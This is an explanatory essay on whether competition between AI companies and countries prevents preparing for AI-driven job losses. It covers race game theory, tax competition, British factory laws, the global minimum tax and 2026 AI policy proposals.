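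Politicians can also override or repeal an automatic trigger. A formula enacted in 1997 was supposed to cut the fees that Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, pays doctors whenever spending grew too fast. Congress repeatedly blocked the cuts from 2003 on and abolished the formula in 2015. Yet Social Security pensions have risen automatically with prices since 1975, and voters would punish anyone who tried to end that. Automatic rules seem to last when they pay many voters. An automatic tax on AI profits would be more like the cuts to doctors' fees, because a few rich companies would have a strong reason to fight it every time it was due to rise.

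## Does competition make preparation unlikely?

Competition makes it hard for a company or country to slow AI development on its own, because rivals that kept going would pull ahead. It also limits how heavily one country can tax AI companies that could move elsewhere. But it does not stop a government from collecting better job statistics or paying unemployment benefits faster, so governments that neglect these must have other reasons.

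### Why two rivals might both rush

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each decide whether to introduce a new system quickly or slowly. Going slowly gives everybody else time to adjust. In each cell, the first number shows how good the result is for A, and the second shows the same for B.

| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A goes slowly | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A goes fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

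Both companies would rather go slowly together than rush together. But if B goes slowly, A gets 4 by rushing instead of 3, and if B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing instead of 0. A therefore rushes whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it could also describe two countries.

Now suppose a government fines companies 2 points for rushing. Rushing then brings A only 2 if B goes slowly, and −1 if B rushes. Both companies now do best by going slowly, so they get 3 each and neither pays the fine. A company that dislikes the race might therefore ask for a rule that restricts every company, including itself. Anthropic says any limits on displacement should cover all firms because "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market".

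The rule works only if the government catches enough offenders. A company gains 1 point by rushing, so a fine of 2 points deters it only if the government catches more than half of the companies that rush. With a fine of 10 points, catching more than a tenth would be enough. Countries have no government above them to collect fines, so a treaty would need inspections and some other penalty, such as losing access to chips.

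Rivals can sometimes restrain each other without a government. Company A could go slowly for as long as company B does, and rush forever once B rushes. By rushing first, B would gain 1 point this year and lose 2 in every later year. But this threat fails if B expects its next system to win the race permanently, because A would then have no later years to punish it in. AI that improves itself might give a company that expectation.

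The numbers also depend on how dangerous the rivals think rushing is. If A believed that rushing alone might cause a disaster that would hurt A too, rushing alone might be worth 2 instead of 4. A would then prefer to go slowly as long as B did, and the two would mainly need to reassure each other. Cold Takes' *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* contrasts a "competition" frame, in which the main question is who builds powerful AI first, with a "caution" frame, in which a careless race could ruin everyone. Karnofsky worries that people grasp the power of AI more easily than its dangers, and conclude that their country has to build it first.

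### More rivals usually mean more risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1 and has a capability set by chance between 0 and a maximum. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of disaster.

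Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. "Enmity" is how much the teams mind losing to a rival. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. At 0.5, it is worth half as much as a team's own success, and at 0 the teams don't care who wins.

Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, neither of which knows who is ahead. By cutting its safety by 0.01, a team raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 0.01 times its safety level. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds one point to the risk of disaster, at an average cost of 0.005. The gain and the cost are equal at a safety level of 0.5. With five teams, each has only a 20% chance of winning anyway, so cutting safety costs it less, and the teams go down to 0.2. The general formula, up to a limit of 1, is

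safety = maximum capability / (enmity × number of teams)

The table shows the risk of disaster when the maximum capability is 1. It also covers cases where teams know their own capability or everyone's, which require different formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
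| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk, but knowing each other's progress increases it. A team that knows it has a comfortable lead can be careful, while one that knows its lead is narrow cuts safety to stay in front. Narrow leads are more common when there are more teams.

Extra rivals can occasionally make the race safer. If capability matters much more than cutting corners, and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. At a maximum capability of 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

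These percentages illustrate the logic of a race and are not predictions. The model also concerns disasters caused by unsafe AI, not lost wages. In the model, a team that causes a disaster gets nothing, so it has some reason to be careful. Competition is probably worse for workers, because a company keeps its profits even if its AI puts a million people out of work.

The finding about knowledge concerns how capable each team is, so it doesn't count against making AI companies more open about their precautions. A government needs the information from audits of those precautions to enforce any safety rule. Armstrong and colleagues leave governments out of the model, although they suggest that teams could merge or agree to be more careful.

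### Is the outcome already fixed?

The founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy, think such efforts can achieve little in the long run. In *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), they argue that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose. Inventors often arrive at the same idea independently. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern way of smelting aluminum in 1886 without knowing of each other's work. Societies that had no contact for thousands of years, such as those of the Aztecs and the Spanish, each developed irrigation, tax officials and standing armies.

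Barnett and colleagues accept that countries can restrain a technology if they have a good substitute. The United States could nearly stop building nuclear power plants because it had coal and gas. But nothing could replace nuclear weapons, and several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, American restrictions on encryption software collapsed within five years.

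They expect AI to follow this second pattern. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but robots could clean a thousand rooms with no one there. On this view, companies that build AI only to assist workers will lose to companies that replace workers.

This conclusion leaves more room for preparation than the paper's title suggests. Barnett and colleagues write that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible" and rule out only abandoning the technology. A government that wants to rebuild its benefit system doesn't need the world to give up AI, and a five-year delay would help it a great deal. Their historical evidence is also of little use for judging such short periods. People in Mesopotamia had writing more than 2,000 years before people in Mexico did, so even a technology that arrives everywhere can arrive much later in some places than in others.

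Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil also don't think competition will prevent governments from sharing the gains. In *Life after work* (2025), they expect wages to collapse but most people to become much richer. Like Pinker, they expect social spending to grow as countries get richer, since in developed countries it has already risen from under 10% of national income in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35%. They calculate that if output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the United States could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. Sterri's reply to Pinker applies here too, because workers won much of the existing social spending while employers still needed them.

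In *Technocalvinism*, Drago objects that nobody could prove the Mechanize argument wrong, because any technology people adopt can be called inevitable and any they don't can be dismissed as not important enough. The Aztecs, for example, put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, although handcarts would have been useful. Drago's main counterexample is renewable energy, which governments subsidized before it could compete. The cost of solar panels fell as companies made more of them. Drago thinks the same could happen with AI that makes workers more productive, especially while ordinary people still have wages to spend on it.

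Solar power shows that governments can change which technology gets adopted, but the change took decades. Solar electricity also does the same job as electricity from coal, whereas AI that needs a worker is a poor substitute for AI that doesn't if the worker accounts for most of the cost. Drago admits that the approach might fail. Both sides also have a commercial interest: the Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement, and Drago's company is building AI that works for individual people.

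Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replies differently, arguing that people's ability to act together can change. Humanity doesn't coordinate well now, but Kulveit thinks it has been improving. The history of nuclear weapons offers some support. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. Competition drove the great powers to build the bomb, but alliances, inspections and a treaty then did much to stop it from spreading.

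### What each kind of preparation costs

The argument from competition is much stronger for some kinds of preparation than for others.

| Preparation | What a country may lose by acting alone | Strength of the argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slowing the development of AI | Its technological and military lead | Strong |
| Slowing the use of AI at work | Lower prices, and some customers | Depends on the industry |
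| Taxing AI profits heavily | Investment, and profits that companies report elsewhere | Moderate |
| Better statistics and benefit systems | Only what they cost | Very weak |

Slowing the use of AI is often less risky than slowing its development. Suppose a country requires employers to give a year's notice before replacing people with software. A hospital that had to keep its receptionists for another year would spend more, but its patients would be unlikely to go abroad. A translation agency could lose its customers to a foreign rival within weeks. The rule would not make the country lose a military lead, because its AI laboratories could continue their research.

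Taxes are harder for one country to impose alone because capital can move. Suppose a country taxes AI profits at 28%, about what it might take to keep the poorer half's share of income at today's level. A company that earns $10 billion a year could save $1.8 billion by reporting its profits in a country that charges 10%. That country gains too, because it collects $1 billion it wouldn't otherwise receive. This is *tax competition*, and it is one reason the average corporate tax rate around the world has fallen from about 40% in 1980 to less than 25%.

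Things that can't be moved abroad are much easier to tax. A company can transfer a patent to a foreign subsidiary with some paperwork, but it can't move land or a finished data center. An AI company that leaves the United States also still owes American sales tax on what it sells to American customers. Tax competition therefore gives governments a reason to tax consumption, land and sales, and makes it risky to rely on a high tax on reported profits.

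Better statistics and benefit systems don't put a country at a disadvantage. No AI company will leave Ohio because the state pays unemployment benefits on time. Reliable benefits might even help a country adopt AI faster, since workers who can count on an income have less reason to resist it. Many American states had outdated payment systems long before anybody worried about an AI race. A simpler explanation than competition for these outdated systems is that voters seldom notice a good one until they need it.

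### British factory laws

Nineteenth-century Britain had a similar argument about working hours. Parliament restricted child labor in cotton mills in 1802 and 1819 but left enforcement to local magistrates, who did little. The Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited children aged nine to twelve to 48 hours a week, and created a national inspectorate. In 1847 Parliament limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day.

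Britain's cotton industry grew after the ten-hour law, and its mills used nearly twice as much raw cotton in 1860 as in 1850. Opponents had warned that shorter hours would let foreign competitors take over the industry. The economist Nassau Senior had claimed in 1837 that a typical cotton mill made its entire net profit in the last hour of the day. If he had been right, a ten-hour day would have ruined the industry. Britain was far ahead of other countries at the time, though, and the same law might have done more damage to a weaker industry.

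The laws had many gaps. At first there were four inspectors for thousands of mills. Parents and employers could lie about children's ages, because England had no national birth register until 1837. Some owners employed people in overlapping shifts, which made it almost impossible for an inspector to tell how long anyone had worked. Parliament addressed this in 1850 by fixing the start and end of the working day. Most other industries remained outside the laws until the 1860s.

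In one of those industries, pottery, 26 firms including Wedgwood asked the government for a law in 1863, saying they could not end the overwork of children by agreement among themselves. Parliament extended the factory laws to potteries the next year. The firms were in the same position as the two AI companies, because each could afford shorter hours only if its competitors had them too.

Barnett and colleagues credit machines with most of the decline in child labor, because they made families rich enough to do without their children's wages. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli also argued, in 1980, that technology and rising incomes mattered more in the long run than the laws did. They may be right about the long run, but the potters needed a solution sooner. Their case is also less encouraging for AI because a British law could bind their main competitors, most of whom were in Britain,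 whereas no single government can bind both American and Chinese AI companies.

### The global minimum tax

Governments have tried to limit tax competition. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinational companies with revenues of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate.

If a company's subsidiary pays 5% in a tax haven, the company's home country can collect the other 10 percentage points of the 15% minimum tax. If it doesn't, other countries where the company does business can. The haven's low rate no longer attracts the company, so the haven may as well charge the 15% itself. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% for large multinationals in 2025. Ireland raised its rate for them from 12.5% to 15%. In 2024 the OECD estimated that the minimum tax would raise $155 billion to $192 billion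 a year worldwide.

The design works even if some countries refuse to join, but it doesn't work well against a very powerful country. The United States, home to most of the largest AI companies, never adopted the rules. President Trump declared in January 2025 that the agreement had no force in the United States, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax on countries that applied it to American companies. The other G7 countries then agreed to exempt American multinationals from the parts that let foreign governments tax profits earned outside their borders, and a wider group of more than 140 countries and territories accepted this in January 2026. A country can still charge American companies the minimum tax on profits they earn within its borders.

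The rules also exempt some profits in proportion to a company's payroll and physical assets. Once the exemption for assets falls to its permanent level of 5%, a company with $20 billion of chips and buildings in a country could earn $1 billion a year there free of the minimum tax. This benefits companies with large data centers. Countries can also keep competing through subsidies.

Even without these gaps, a 15% minimum would weaken tax competition but not end it. The AI company in the earlier example would still have a strong reason to leave a country that charged 28%, because moving to one that charged 15% would save it $1.3 billion a year, compared with $1.8 billion at 10%.

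### What governments did in 2026

In 2026 governments mostly relied on voluntary measures, and the strictest ones were still proposals in early December.

| Measure | Status | Binding on companies? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order on access to new models, June | Signed | No |
| US accord with AI companies, September | Agreed | No |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts | Proposed in Congress | Yes, if passed |
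| Transfer of half of AI companies' stock to a US public fund | Proposed in Congress | Yes, if passed |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain | Undecided |

The June order asks companies to give the American government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). In September the administration announced an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The president also signed an order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*).

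The accord has since become more specific. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Because the companies committed together, none has to be the only one slowing down for an audit. But the accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Auditors could make it easier to catch a company that takes risks, but the companies face no equivalent of the fine in the example.

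Congress has moved slowly. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate had no timetable for votes on its own bills, which ranged from an AI "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Nix (2026) found little agreement among lawmakers about what to do (*The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*).

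The proposals became stronger in the autumn. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its original July version had a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, which leaves stronger state laws in place.

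The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to the rule in the payoff table. One of its three backers is a Republican. It would let the government limit how fast the capabilities of advanced models grow. Such a limit would apply to American developers together, so none would fall behind another by obeying, but it would not restrain developers in China. Most of the Act's measures would not start for 18 months, though the government could order an emergency halt almost immediately.

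Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to agree an international "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers are open about risks, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves the public. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) points out that Britain needs the United States and China on board. Those countries have the strongest AI companies.

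Britain's latest budget provides another £500 million for testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defenses, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Britain did not need anyone else's agreement to improve its own defenses in this way. Such spending is what we would expect if competition mainly blocks measures that could make a country lose its lead.

But competition doesn't explain why preparation for job losses has received so little attention. The three American safety bills and the compact deal mainly with dangerous AI, not with how people would live without wages.

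### What AI companies propose and what they pay for

AI companies have made some of the boldest economic proposals. In April, OpenAI called for a public wealth fund, taxes on automated labor, trials of a 32-hour week, and benefits that rise automatically when AI displaces enough workers. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) described the plan as partly "a strategy to shape regulation before regulation shapes it". Anthropic promised to put at least 5% of its shares in a public-benefit fund as it prepared to sell shares to the public and faced growing hostility to AI, according to Rao's *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (2026).

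Companies and their leaders have also tried to influence the rules they face. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the federal government to override state AI laws. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and opposes candidates who favor strict state regulation of AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Hashim and colleagues expect the AI industry to spend far more on the 2028 elections than on the 2026 midterms.

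A company caught in a race should want a single rule for everyone, so it can consistently support national rules while opposing state ones. But a company that wants hardly any regulation would also benefit from a weak national rule that overrides strong state laws. A better test is whether a company supports a particular bill that would cost it money or time. The pottery owners passed this test in 1863 by asking for laws that textile mills already had to obey. Altman described OpenAI's April plan only as a starting point.

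Lobbying would remain a problem even without competition, because a company with no rivals would still have good reason to fight a law that took half of its stock.

Voters seem willing to support such a law. Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, reports a poll of 1,690 American adults by the research firm Verasight. In it, 69% favored moving half of the largest AI companies' stock into a public fund, as Sanders's bill would do. Support was still 64% when the question mentioned Sanders. About 81% wanted the government to be able to block risky AI systems, and 43% thought rules proposed by AI companies were designed to benefit the companies.

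This support may be less solid than it looks. Few people have heard the arguments against the fund, such as the losses it could cause for pension savers who own the same shares, and companies could spend heavily to publicize them. Only 30% of respondents trusted the government more than leading AI developers to judge whether a model is safe, so many respondents might also doubt that the government would manage the fund well.

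Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may make a vote on the fund more likely. Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.
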